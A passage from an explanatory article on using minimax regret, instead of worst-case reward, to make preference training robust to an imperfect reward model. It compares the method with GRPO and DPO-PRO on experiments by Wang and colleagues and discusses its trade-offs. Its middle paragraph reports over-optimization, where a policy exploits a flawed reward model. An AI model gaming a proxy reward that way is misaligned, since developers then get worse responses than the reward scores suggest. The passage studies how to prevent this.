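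The best regret version beat GRPO by 0.16. Part of that lead may come from tuning, since Wang and colleagues searched 20 combinations of α and τ for this version and used the gold model to tune their settings. Choosing each method's peak also requires the gold score, which a developer would not have for real users.

Every method in the comparison ran without the most common safeguard, a KL penalty for straying from the initial policy, so the results don't show whether using regret works better than a well-tuned KL penalty.

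Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other reward models. The methods ended with similar results with the one that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, as expected when there is little error to guard against. Over-optimization was worse and the methods differed more with the other, which agreed on only 73.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that regret helps most when the reward model is informative but imperfect. No humans judged the responses, and a model with 0.5 billion parameters is very small, so the ranking may not hold for larger models or human users.

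### When regret is too cautious, or not cautious enough

To compute regret, a developer must know the best available choice in every scenario. Wang and colleagues can do this because their set has a simple shape, but many minimax regret problems are far harder to solve than their worst-case counterparts. The choice that minimizes the largest regret also depends on which alternatives are available. If the earlier example included a response C, with a reward anywhere between −5 and 2.2, and the model had to commit to one response, the largest regret would be 2.0 for A, 1.8 for B and 6.8 for C. Adding C would therefore change the choice from A to B, even though C itself would never be chosen. When one alternative could beat all the others, A and B are compared with the same benchmark, so regret ranks them in the same order as worst-case reward.

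With a large budget, the regret objective also gives more probability to bad responses. In the table of three responses, the one that scored 0 gets 13% of the probability at a budget of 3, and its share approaches one third as the budget grows. The policy therefore moves towards choosing responses at random, whereas DPO-PRO moves back towards the reference policy, which at least writes sensible text. An excessive budget for regret could thus be worse than no preference training.

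Minimizing regret can also protect too little, because a missed gain counts as much as a loss of the same size. In the example with A and B, it selects A, which may earn only 0.2 but could earn 1.8. That is reasonable if the reward measures how well a model writes film reviews. But if the response is medical advice and any reward below 0.3 means harm to the patient, B is the better choice, and the worst-case criterion selects it.
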